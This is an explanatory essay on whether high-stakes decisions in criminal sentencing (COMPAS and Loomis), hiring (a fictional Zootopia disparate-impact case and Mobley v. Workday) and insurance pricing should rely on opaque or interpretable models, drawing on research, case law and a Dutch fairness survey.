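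The claim is strongest for welfare benefits, because the law sets the conditions and anyone who meets them has a right to the money. Suppose a welfare office uses an uninterpretable model to look for fraud. If a high score only leads an inspector to check a claimant's papers, the model works much like the one that sends a mole for biopsy. The office should also check some people with low scores, or it will never learn whom the model misses. But if the office stops a claimant's payments because of the score, it replaces the legal conditions with a prediction. A trial might show that the office now loses less money to fraud, but it can't show whether that claimant meets the conditions.

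## A criminal risk score and the short rule that matched it

American courts use predictions about reoffending when they sentence people. One of the most common tools is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which rates a defendant's risk from 1 to 10 using a formula that its owner keeps secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the defendant argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that the sentencing judge should not have used a score that nobody outside the company could examine.

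### What Loomis could check

Prosecutors in La Crosse believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that gave Loomis high COMPAS scores for all three risks the tool measures: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Officials cautioned in the same report that the scores should not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge nevertheless cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in prison and five years of supervision.

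Loomis argued that the use of the score violated his right to due process, meaning fair legal procedure. He said that he could not test whether the score was accurate, that it described a group instead of him, and that it took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments.

On accuracy, the justices pointed out that Loomis had seen the same scores as the judge, with a list of 21 questions and answers about his record. He could have objected if, say, the list showed 12 previous arrests and he really had 10. But he could not find out whether the two extra arrests affected his score.

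On the second argument, the justices agreed that it would be wrong for the score to decide a sentence by itself. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledges that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and past failures under supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if they have never been violent. The justices thought that a judge who weighs the score with other facts is still sentencing an individual. On sex, they accepted that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored this would be less accurate for both. Because the formula was secret, the two sides could not agree on how it used sex.

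The court let judges consider COMPAS scores within limits. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report that contains a score must now warn the judge that:

- the company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
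- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant checking as populations change;
- the company developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

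Loomis's sentence stood, partly because the judge said it would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. That is an awkward defence of the tool, because a judge doesn't need a score that changes nothing. When a score does change a decision, the defendant needs a way to test it. The warnings are a reason for caution, but judges can't use them to work out whether a particular score is too high or too low. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The lawyers had few answers when the justices asked how COMPAS worked, and the court had refused to accept a brief from the company that made it.

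### A secret formula, not an inscrutable one

Rudin (2018) notes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that experts designed COMPAS from surveys and their own knowledge, without machine learning. The COMPAS documentation suggests that people could follow the formula if the company published it, as with the letting agency's tenant score.

Secrecy also hides ordinary mistakes. COMPAS uses answers to 137 questions. If the people who enter the answers get 1% of them wrong, about 75% of forms will have at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁷). Rudin adds that the score doesn't depend on how serious the current crime is, and that many judges may not know this. A judge who assumes the score already accounts for the crime's seriousness will combine the two wrongly.

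### Looking for a hidden pattern

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid used the records of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, to test whether COMPAS's many questions pick up something that a judge would miss (Dartmouth College, *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers*, 2018). They recruited people online who were presumed to have no experience of criminal justice and showed them short descriptions containing seven facts about each defendant, such as age, sex and criminal history. The participants predicted who would commit another crime within two years. About 48% of the defendants had done so, so answering "no" every time would have been right 52% of the time. The participants' pooled answers were right 67% of the time, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS.

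Dressel and Farid also trained simple models that add up weighted facts. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, a model using the same seven facts was slightly more accurate than COMPAS, and one using only age and the number of previous convictions performed almost identically to COMPAS.

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, made the model simpler still. Their algorithm, CORELS, searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises

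share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

They set λ at 0.005, so an extra rule has to correct at least 5 cases in every 1,000 to earn its place. There are far too many possible lists to try them all. CORELS therefore works out the best result that any list with a given beginning could achieve, and skips all of those lists if that is worse than the best list it already has. When it finishes, it has proved that no other list made from the same conditions does better on the training data. One of the lists it found for Broward County is:

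1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Lists like this one were about as accurate as COMPAS across ten rounds of testing on records kept out of training. The COMPAS figures in the table differ slightly because the tests did not all use the same cases.

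| Method | Facts used | Accuracy | COMPAS in the same comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| People recruited online, answers pooled | 7 | 67% | 65.2% |
| Weighted sum | 7 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| CORELS rule lists | 3 (age, sex, prior offences) | 66.5% | 66.0% |

More complex methods, such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, did not do significantly better than the short lists. So there is no sign in these records that COMPAS had found a pattern worth keeping secret. The 137 answers may still contain useful information that COMPAS doesn't use, but nobody could test that with the public data, which don't include the answers.

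### When people do worse than a formula

Corrections researchers Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues disputed Dressel and Farid's conclusions. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. They got nearly the same result, but found that the original conditions had favoured people, who learned after each answer whether they were right. Judges seldom get that feedback. When Lin and colleagues asked about violent crime, for which 11% of the defendants were rearrested, COMPAS was right 89% of the time and people without feedback 60%. Most of that gap came from people overestimating the risk, since predicting "no" for everyone would also have been right 89% of the time.

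More information helped formulas but not people. In one set of records from another state, 9% of offenders returned to prison. Lin and colleagues added ten facts about each offender, such as employment and drug use, and used each method to select the riskier half. The half that people selected included 58% of those who returned, compared with 74% for an existing risk tool and 80% for the team's own model. These results are a good argument for using formulas in court, but not for using secret or inscrutable ones, because the team's model was a simple weighted sum.

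### Two good rules, two answers

A readable rule has the advantage that people can object to it. The first line of the CORELS list predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no previous offences, but the list predicts no arrest for a 19-year-old woman with the same record. A judge would notice this at once. Like COMPAS, the list also wrongly flags Black defendants more often than White ones. Angelino and colleagues suggest this is because the Black defendants in these records tended to be younger and had 4.4 past crimes on average, against 2.6 for White defendants. Lawyers can then argue about how far those numbers reflect where the police patrol rather than what people did.

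When the team allowed CORELS to use only age and prior offences, it chose a different list, which predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences and for anyone under 25 with two or three. Its accuracy is again comparable to that of COMPAS, but it predicts no arrest for the 19-year-old man with a clean record. Dressel and Farid's participants were also about as accurate as COMPAS, but agreed with it on only 69.2% of the defendants. A court therefore can't cite accuracy to explain to a defendant why it used a tool that rates him as dangerous instead of an equally accurate one that doesn't.

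The set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one is called the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. In symbols,

R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

where F is the collection of models under consideration, L(f) is the error of model f, f* is the model with the smallest error, and ε is the extra error that people are willing to accept.

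Rudin uses this idea to explain why an accurate simple model often exists. If no place in a country is more than five miles from a village, any circle with a five-mile radius must contain a village. In this analogy, the places are models and the villages are simple models. If every complex model has a simple one close to it, and the Rashomon set is big enough to contain such a circle, at least one simple model is nearly as accurate as the best. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives the conditions under which this holds.

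*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) explains that chance is one thing that makes the set large. Whether the police arrest someone again depends partly on luck and unrecorded events. No model can predict those, so many different models are about equally good. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests, as a rule of thumb, training several very different kinds of model to see whether they perform alike, as they did in Broward County. If they do, the set is probably large and a search for a simple model is worth the effort. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports that most real tabular datasets seem to have large Rashomon sets, but adds that it is easy to construct cases where the set is tiny.

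### Rudin's proposal

Rudin wants organisations to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, instead of opaque models with explanations produced afterwards that may misdescribe the models. She considers two laws. The first would forbid an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable one performs equally well, so sellers would have to show that no such model exists. The second would only require sellers to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

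Rudin writes that she has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box that predicts default and then explain it. Interpretable models were just as accurate as black boxes on FICO's data, and one of them won a prize. Interpretable models can also lead to better predictions. When Rudin helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions much more.

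Companies have little reason to look for such models, because it is hard to charge a licence fee for three lines of rules. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and publishing the result. Her first law would also be difficult to enforce, because a seller who fails to find a simple model hasn't shown that none exists, and may not have searched thoroughly. CORELS can prove that a rule list is the best of its kind, but not that every other kind of interpretable model would be worse. The second law is easier to apply, especially if outsiders get the data and can try to build interpretable models themselves.

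Neither law would deal with nonintuitive rules such as the one about radishes, which is already easy to read. Rudin argues that an interpretable model can often find the same hidden patterns as a black box. That helps accuracy, but it means some of the model's rules may be just as strange.

### How much accuracy a simple model costs

Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, propose measuring the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability separately for each problem. They choose a measure of complexity, such as the number of rules, and find the most accurate model at each level of complexity. Plotting these models as a curve shows how much accuracy people give up by choosing a simpler one.

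In recent studies of data in tables, interpretable models have performed almost as well as opaque ones. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared several opaque models with an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate readable curve for each fact about a patient. The explainable model scored 0.8430, against 0.8439 and 0.8440 for the two best opaque ones. It took a tenth of a second to assess 88,413 people, while one of the opaque models needed about 19 minutes.

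*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) reports an accuracy of 82.88% across 55 datasets, within 0.2% of a comparable opaque model. Each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases, and users can see the weights. But a neural network determines which past cases count as similar, so a person cannot follow the whole process from input to output.

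Other results show a small loss of accuracy from using interpretable models. The interpretable network in *XNNTab* (2025) beat standard interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested, so the standard ones were less accurate than they could have been. It was slightly less accurate than XGBoost, a popular opaque method, on three of them. A gap of 0.2 percentage points would mean about 200 more mistakes for a lender with 100,000 applicants. But a readable model may also help applicants and staff catch mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed.

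Building a good simple model takes more work because the computational search is harder and experts in the subject are often needed. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce especially compact models took significantly longer to train. Rudin thinks the extra work is justified when a flawed model could keep someone in prison.

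The case for simple models is weakest for images and text. A single pixel means nothing on its own, unlike age or prior offences, and the effect of a word depends on the words around it. Rudin describes an image classifier that compares parts of a bird with parts of birds in its training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It is about as accurate as the ordinary networks it is based on. People can see which parts it matched, but the network's internal numbers determine what counts as a match. If some of a network's accuracy comes from patterns that people cannot see, a model limited to visible patterns loses that accuracy, as the robust classifier did on CIFAR-10.

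### What the law requires instead

The main legal rules require less than Rudin proposes. She reads European data protection law as requiring at most an explanation, not an interpretable model, and says it is unclear whether the explanation must be accurate. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, but it does not ban an opaque model when a simple one works equally well.

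The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed COMPAS, with warnings and limits on its use. In a footnote to her opinion, Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model using four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS. Under Rudin's first proposal, that finding could have been enough to keep COMPAS out of court.

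## A hiring model that predicts well for reasons nobody can give

COMPAS was no more accurate than a short rule anyone can read. The law has a harder problem when a model predicts well but shuts out a protected group, and nobody can explain why it does either. *Incomprehensible Discrimination* (2017), by the law professor James Grimmelmann and the epidemiologist Daniel Westreich, explores this problem through a fictional court ruling about a police force of animals. The ruling is set in the state of Zootopia, where American federal law applies, except that "race" includes an animal's species and diet.

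### The police department and its four officers

The Zootopia Police Department used to favour carnivores openly. After a lawsuit, it agreed to promote officers based on the Bellwether Index, a measure of job performance that combines case closure rates, supervisors' ratings, civilian complaints and an exam. Applicants don't have a score yet, so an officer named Clawhauser trained a model on the files of past and present employees to predict it.

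The files held thousands of facts about each employee, including credit score, preferred snacks, home address and favourite song by the pop singer Gazelle. Clawhauser deleted species and other protected characteristics before training. The resulting formula is very complex. For example, preferring the song "Try Everything" adds 1.8 points to the score of an applicant otherwise just like Clawhauser. At first, the department hired everyone who scored at least 120. It had previously hired herbivores roughly in proportion to their share of applicants, but with the model it has hired almost only carnivores.

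Grimmelmann and Westreich rule out the usual explanations for a biased model. The trial court found too little evidence that the files were inaccurate, that there were too few of them, or that anyone chose the index or the threshold to harm herbivores. Better data would therefore not solve the problem. The two sides agree that these four officers are representative of all the records:

| Officer | Diet | Job performance | Model score |
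|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Herbivore | 50 | 100 |
| Charles | Herbivore | 150 | 100 |
| Bert | Carnivore | 100 | 150 |
| Denise | Carnivore | 200 | 150 |

The score does predict performance. The officers who score 100 have an average performance of (50 + 150)/2 = 100, and those who score 150 have an average of (100 + 200)/2 = 150. With no information about the individual officers, the best guess for each is the overall average of 125, which gives an average squared error of (75² + 25² + 25² + 75²)/4 = 3,125. Using each officer's score as the guess would be off by 50 every time, which lowers the average squared error to 2,500.

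But someone who knew only the officers' diets could do equally well by guessing 100 for herbivores and 150 for carnivores. Knowing the scores too would not improve these guesses, because Amy and Charles have the same score, as do Bert and Denise, even though Charles performs far better than Amy. With a threshold of 120, the department would hire Bert and reject Charles, who is the better officer.

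A model that used only home addresses could produce the same four scores by giving 150 to applicants from Tundratown and Outback Island, where Bert the polar bear and Denise the dingo live, and 100 to everyone else. Clawhauser's model may be doing this in a more complicated way. Deleting the species column did not remove information about species from the data, just as deleting race from hospital records does not remove it from X-rays.

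### How the disparate-impact test works

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer who treats people differently because of such a trait commits disparate treatment. Hiring only carnivores would be disparate treatment, even though carnivores perform better on average.

An employer can also break the law without intending to. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school education or a pass in an intelligence test. Both requirements disadvantaged Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. A claim of disparate impact now has three steps, which the Justice Department's legal advisers set out in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026):

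1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

When nobody knows the answer, the side with the burden of proof loses. In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled that workers had to disprove an employer's justification. Congress reversed this in 1991, so employers must now prove their justification, but the statute doesn't define "business necessity".

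In Zootopia, the Ruminant Defense League could easily show that the model has a disparate impact. But the appeal court held that the department had justified the model by showing that its scores correlate with performance. To win, the League would have had to propose a method that predicts equally well and excludes fewer herbivores. The judges sympathised with its complaint that it had to "improve on an algorithm it did not create and does not understand", but ruled against it.

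### Why the fictional court wants an explanation

The Zootopia Supreme Court reversed that decision because the evidence fits two explanations. The facts in the files may reveal qualities that make a good officer and happen to be more common among carnivores. Or they may only reveal an applicant's species, and predict performance because carnivores do better on average. The justices held that an employer whose model has a disparate impact must explain why the model predicts performance, and that a correlation is not enough. They sent the case back so that the department could try to give that explanation.

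They have in mind a causal explanation. It is easy to see why a fast runner catches more suspects. To justify the question about songs, the department might produce evidence that up-tempo music motivates officers to exercise, which helps them in a chase. If it found instead that motivated officers just like such music, it could drop the question and measure motivation directly. The justices point to a real precedent, which the lender's radish rule would not satisfy. In 1997, a US banking regulator said that a factor in a credit score should have "an understandable relationship to an individual applicant's creditworthiness".

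The justices place the burden on the department because it has the data and the software and chose to use them. They won't force it to publish the model, but if it keeps the model secret, it can't cite the model's accuracy in its defence. The department also gains nothing by not examining the model closely, because its liability doesn't depend on what it knew.

The case of the four officers is easier than many real ones because arithmetic alone shows that their scores add nothing to what diet already predicts. Suppose instead that officers who like "Try Everything" perform 20 points better than others with the same diet, but that 60% of carnivores and only 20% of herbivores like it. If 100 of each apply and the department hires everyone who likes the song, it will hire 60 carnivores and 20 herbivores. Liking the song now predicts something that diet doesn't, but nobody knows why. It could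 be a proxy for a particular species of herbivore or reflect a quality that makes a good officer.

The department would have to stop using this pattern unless it found the cause, and it might lose some good officers as a result. If it kept using the pattern, herbivores would lose jobs because of something they cannot investigate. It seems fairer for the department to bear the loss, because it benefits from the model and can study it or stop using it. But requiring explanations also rewards employers who are good at inventing them, so judges would need to insist on evidence. The ruling is unclear about how much evidence is enough. It describes causal proof as preferable rather than "absolutely required", but rejects purely statistical proof and does not accept an incomprehensible model as a business necessity.

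The requirement applies only when a model disadvantages a protected group. An employer could still use a rule that nobody can explain if it harmed people at random or harmed a group with no social meaning.

### Whether existing law would let the model stand

Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, whose article *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) prompted the fictional ruling, think the employer would win under current law. If job performance is a legitimate thing to predict, a model that predicts it well will usually count as job related.

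Barocas and Selbst also doubt that the law would allow an employer to adjust the scores to help the excluded group. New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did better. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment, since the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. They therefore expect data mining to "exacerbate existing inequalities in difficult-to-counter ways".

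The federal rules on hiring tests support their reading. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which date from 1978, give employers three ways to validate a test:

- Content validity: the test is a sample of the work itself, such as a typing test for a typist.
- Construct validity: the test measures a trait that matters for the job, such as stamina for a firefighter.
- Criterion validity: scores on the test correlate with performance on the job, generally at the 5% level of statistical significance.

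Under the Guidelines, Clawhauser's model could pass a test of criterion validity with enough records, even if nobody could explain its predictions. The fictional justices have to reject that part of the Guidelines to reach their result. Grimmelmann and Westreich describe themselves as only slightly more optimistic than Barocas and Selbst. They show that judges could read "business necessity" to require an explanation without a new law, but not that they will.

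### What outsiders can learn by testing the model

*Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. Human employers may lie about why they rejected someone, or may not know the reason themselves. This weakens the fictional ruling's assumption that an employer can find out why a traditional selection procedure works by asking the people who designed it.

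Investigators can rerun a model with one fact changed as often as they like, which they can't do with a manager's decision. They can also examine the training data and the outcome the model was meant to predict. Kleinberg and colleagues want investigators to use this information to find out whether a gap in hiring comes from the employer's choices or from inequality that existed before anyone applied, such as unequal schools.

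In Zootopia, the League's experts could check whether the scores predict performance among herbivores alone. They could also retrain the model without addresses or songs, then see how much accuracy it loses and how many more herbivores qualify. If it lost almost no accuracy, the League would have the alternative that the appeal court demanded. This is realistic, because very different rules were about equally accurate on the Florida crime records. But the experts need the training data and permission to experiment. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require employers to keep the data and allow such experiments, and they warn that without these safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

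They also challenge the habit of deleting protected characteristics. Suppose that teachers write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race. Only a model that knows each student's race can learn that students in that group do better at college than their letters suggest, and correct for it. Accuracy can also help disadvantaged groups in other ways. In earlier research on bail decisions in New York, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that if judges used an algorithm to choose whom to detain, they could in principle jail 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic people, who make up nine in ten jail inmates, would benefit most.

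Testing can show what people gain and lose by using a true but strange pattern, though not why the pattern holds. The department might learn that dropping the song would lower recruits' average performance by two points and let in 15 more herbivores a year. People can debate whether that trade-off is worthwhile without knowing what the song has to do with police work. But they would still be relying on the pattern to hold for future applicants.

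### Records and reasons

In 2018 Selbst and Barocas proposed that organisations document how they build their models, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. They think an organisation can sometimes justify a strange rule by showing that it built the model carefully.

Clawhauser's statement to the court is a partial record of this kind. In it, he explains why he chose the Bellwether Index and says that he deleted protected characteristics. A fuller record would show whether he checked the model's effect on herbivores before the department used it, and what he did when the department stopped hiring them. It might also show that he rejected an equally accurate model that would have let in more herbivores, which would give the League its alternative.

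Documentation is therefore a strong safeguard against carelessness and concealment. But it can't settle whether a favourite song is a fair reason to reject someone, any more than it could for radishes. The trial court reviewed most of Clawhauser's choices and found none unlawful, but its review didn't explain why the song helped the model predict well.

The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019), starts from the duty of rule-makers to give reasons, whereas most of the debate about explanation concerns what to tell the person affected by a decision. She points out that people who design a model set the criteria for many future cases, much as a government agency does when it writes a regulation. American agencies generally have to give reasons for their regulations, which helps others check whether the rules serve their purpose.

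Strandburg thinks designers can explain a great deal about an inscrutable model, including its purpose, its design and how people will use it. These explanations can serve many of the same purposes as reasons in ordinary rule-making. But if nobody can understand the model's criteria, it is harder to judge whether they will suit unusual cases or new conditions, and harder for data scientists and subject experts to work together.

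If the police department had owed such reasons, it would have had to defend its model before using it, instead of after two years of hiring carnivores. Experienced officers could have asked why the data included songs. If nobody knew, the department could honestly have said only that the songs predicted the performance of past officers. That might justify a small trial, but it is a poor reason to give herbivores for keeping them out of the police.

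### What the federal government has changed since 2025

The US government has moved in the opposite direction from the fictional court. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make disparate-impact cases a lower priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). On June 9, 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that its approach to disparate impact was unconstitutional. It argued that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid it, and that disparate impact should serve only to expose likely intentional discrimination. On this reading:

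- Applicants must prove that the specific practice they challenge caused the gap.
- Employers need to show only that the practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose.
- Applicants must prove that an alternative would be equally effective, including in cost, and they fail if this is reasonably debatable.

The Zootopia department would probably win under these standards, since a model that predicts performance is helpful. Not understanding the model would hurt the applicants, who would have to find a better one.

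The fictional court rejects the Uniform Guidelines because they let an employer validate a test with statistics alone, while the Office of Legal Counsel rejects them because it considers the validation requirements far too heavy. The Office complains that employers must document 34 "essential" items for a statistical study. Yet some of those items, such as a full description of how the employer measured performance, are the kind of record that Selbst and Barocas want.

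The opinion does not change Title VII or bind the courts, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out. Workers can still bring private claims and claims under state law, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The Office of Legal Counsel did not address age discrimination, which a separate statute covers. In a reply presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), the legal scholars Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the opinion misdescribes how the standard of proof works and misreads Title VII.

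Federal agencies are already acting on the opinion. The government's personnel office, OPM, removed the Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring rules in July. The EEOC plans to withdraw them altogether and has sent its proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The EEOC has also voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, December 8, 2026). It had used these reports for six decades to look for signs of discrimination. Without them, federal officials are less likely to notice if a company's new model shuts out one group, as the police department's model did.

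### The lawsuit against Workday

Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair, warns that AI screening can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she calls existing civil rights law one of the few tools available until Congress passes new laws.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California is considering how that law applies to hiring software. Derek Mobley says Workday's screening software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). In 2024 the court held that a company that supplies such software can be liable as an agent of the employers who use it. In 2025 it let applicants aged 40 and over pursue an age-discrimination claim together.

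In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss further discrimination claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The claims include disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). The ruling lets the case continue but does not decide whether the software discriminates. If Workday defends its software as job related, the court may have to decide whether a correlation with performance is enough to show that it is.

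## Insurance priced on traits with no evident link to risk

People born in March are not a protected group, so they would have no discrimination claim if a police department rejected them for their birth month. Insurers already set prices by traits about as odd as birth month. This is usually lawful, but many people think it unfair even when it harms no protected group.

### House numbers, car colours and postcodes

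An insurer puts each customer in a risk pool, a group of people with the same characteristics, and uses past claims to estimate what the group will cost. If 10% of a pool claims each year and the average claim is €3,000, the expected cost is €300 per customer. The premium is this expected cost plus an amount for expenses and profit.

For more than a century, insurers formed these pools from a few facts that customers gave them, such as their age or type of car. Machine learning lets insurers look for patterns in far more data, including bank records and online searches. Insurers in Europe are adopting this practice slowly, according to *AI, insurance, discrimination and unfair differentiation. An overview and research agenda* (van Bekkum, Zuiderveen Borgesius and Heskes, 2024).

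A Dutch consumer organisation found that some car insurers charged people more if their house number included a letter, such as 11B. In Radboud University's *Consumers consider price discrimination by insurers to be unfair*, van Bekkum says insurers point to a correlation between house numbers and things like income or local crime. A very high house number, for instance, may mean a block of flats in an area with more crime. The rule is easy to understand but nonintuitive, because few customers could guess what a letter has to do with car accidents.

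Customers may be dissatisfied even when the insurer knows why a trait raises risk. Van Bekkum and colleagues imagine a car colour that matches the houses in certain cities, so that other drivers fail to see the car in some kinds of light. The insurer would have a true causal explanation for charging more, but a customer who enters the colour on a website would see only the price go up.

EU law forbids insurers to discriminate by sex or ethnicity, and some member states protect other traits. When a Dutch insurer refused home insurance to people living in caravans, the national equality body ruled that this was ethnic discrimination because it affected all Roma. But when a life insurer asked whether it could charge more in poorer postcodes, where people die younger, the same body said yes, because Dutch law does not protect people from unequal treatment based on income. People charged more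 because their house number contains a letter have no claim either, unless they can show disparate impact on a protected group.

### What 999 Dutch people found fair

In *Discrimination and AI in Insurance* (2025), Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues asked members of an online panel in the Netherlands about such practices. Of the 1,102 people who finished the questionnaire, they excluded 96 who took less than four minutes and six who failed both attention checks. Another person asked to have their answers deleted, which left 999.

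Respondents read one-sentence examples, such as "The insurer determines the premium based on the postal code of the consumer". They then separately rated how far they agreed that the practice was fair, acceptable and logical, and that it let the policyholder influence the premium. The scale ran from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree), with 3 as neutral. All the examples in the table concern car insurance except the step counter example, in which policyholders got a discount on life insurance for walking more than 10,000 steps a day.

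| Basis for the premium | Logical | Can be influenced | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd house number | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Letter in the house number | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Colour of the car | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Gender | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Step counter | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Postcode | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Top speed of the car | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Age | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Price of the car | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
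| Driving style, recorded by a tracker | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.3 |

Only the price of the car and the tracker scored above neutral for fairness. Respondents largely agreed that the illogical practices were unfair but disagreed more about the logical ones. Differences in how logical people found the practices accounted for 84% of the variation in how fair they found them, compared with 54% for influence.

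The 84% probably overstates how much a link to risk matters to people. Another question described an insurer that charges more for burglary insurance in neighbourhoods with more burglaries, so poorer people pay more on average. The link to risk is clear, but respondents rated this practice 2.0 for logic and 1.8 for fairness. Some of them may have used "not logical" to mean they disapproved. The answers about influence are also puzzling, because age scored slightly higher than car colour, even though people can choose only the colour.

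Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues add that the sample was not fully representative, and that people may buy a policy they call unacceptable if it is cheaper. The researchers also did not tell respondents why an insurer might care about house numbers. An explanation might have changed some answers, though they doubt that explaining a practice necessarily makes it fairer.

### Relevance, control and solidarity

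The answers reflect at least three norms. Relevance requires a price to depend on facts related to the risk. Control requires that people be able to influence what they pay. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished "option luck", the result of a gamble that someone could have declined, from "brute luck", such as being hit by a meteorite. A driver who pays more because she lives at 11B has bad brute luck, unlike one who takes a gamble by buying a fast car.

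Solidarity means that people with low risks help to pay for people with high ones. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 drivers. The 900 without a letter in their house number cost it €300 each per year, and the 100 with a letter cost €360 each. If everyone pays the same, the price before expenses is

(900 × €300 + 100 × €360) / 1,000 = €306

Under the shared price, each driver without a letter pays €6 more and each driver with one pays €54 less. Solidarity is a reason to share the price even if everyone understands why the letter predicts claims, and it is a stronger reason if the drivers with letters are also poorer.

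The three norms often conflict. Age is relevant to accident risk, but nobody can change it. A tracker measures how people drive, which is relevant and which they can change, but it also lets the insurer watch them, and the worst drivers may face premiums they cannot afford. Van Bekkum and colleagues point out that richer people can more easily give up the discount to keep their privacy. In the United Kingdom, many young drivers seem unable to afford car insurance without a tracker.

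### Whether an accurate price is a fair price

Many insurers would reply that a fair price matches the risk. Michael Walters argued in 1981 that a premium should basically reflect the losses the insurer expects from that customer. On this view, the 900 drivers in the example have grounds to complain if they must pay €6 towards other people's accidents. Insurers have rejected past proposals to require that a risk factor have a demonstrable causal link to claims.

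Competition strengthens the reply. If one insurer charges everyone €306, a rival can offer €300 to drivers without a letter and take all 900 of them. The first insurer is left with 100 drivers who each pay €306 and cost €360. A single insurer therefore can't easily stop using an accurate pattern, but this is no objection to a law that stops all insurers at once. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that insurers could not set prices by sex, although women live longer than men on average.

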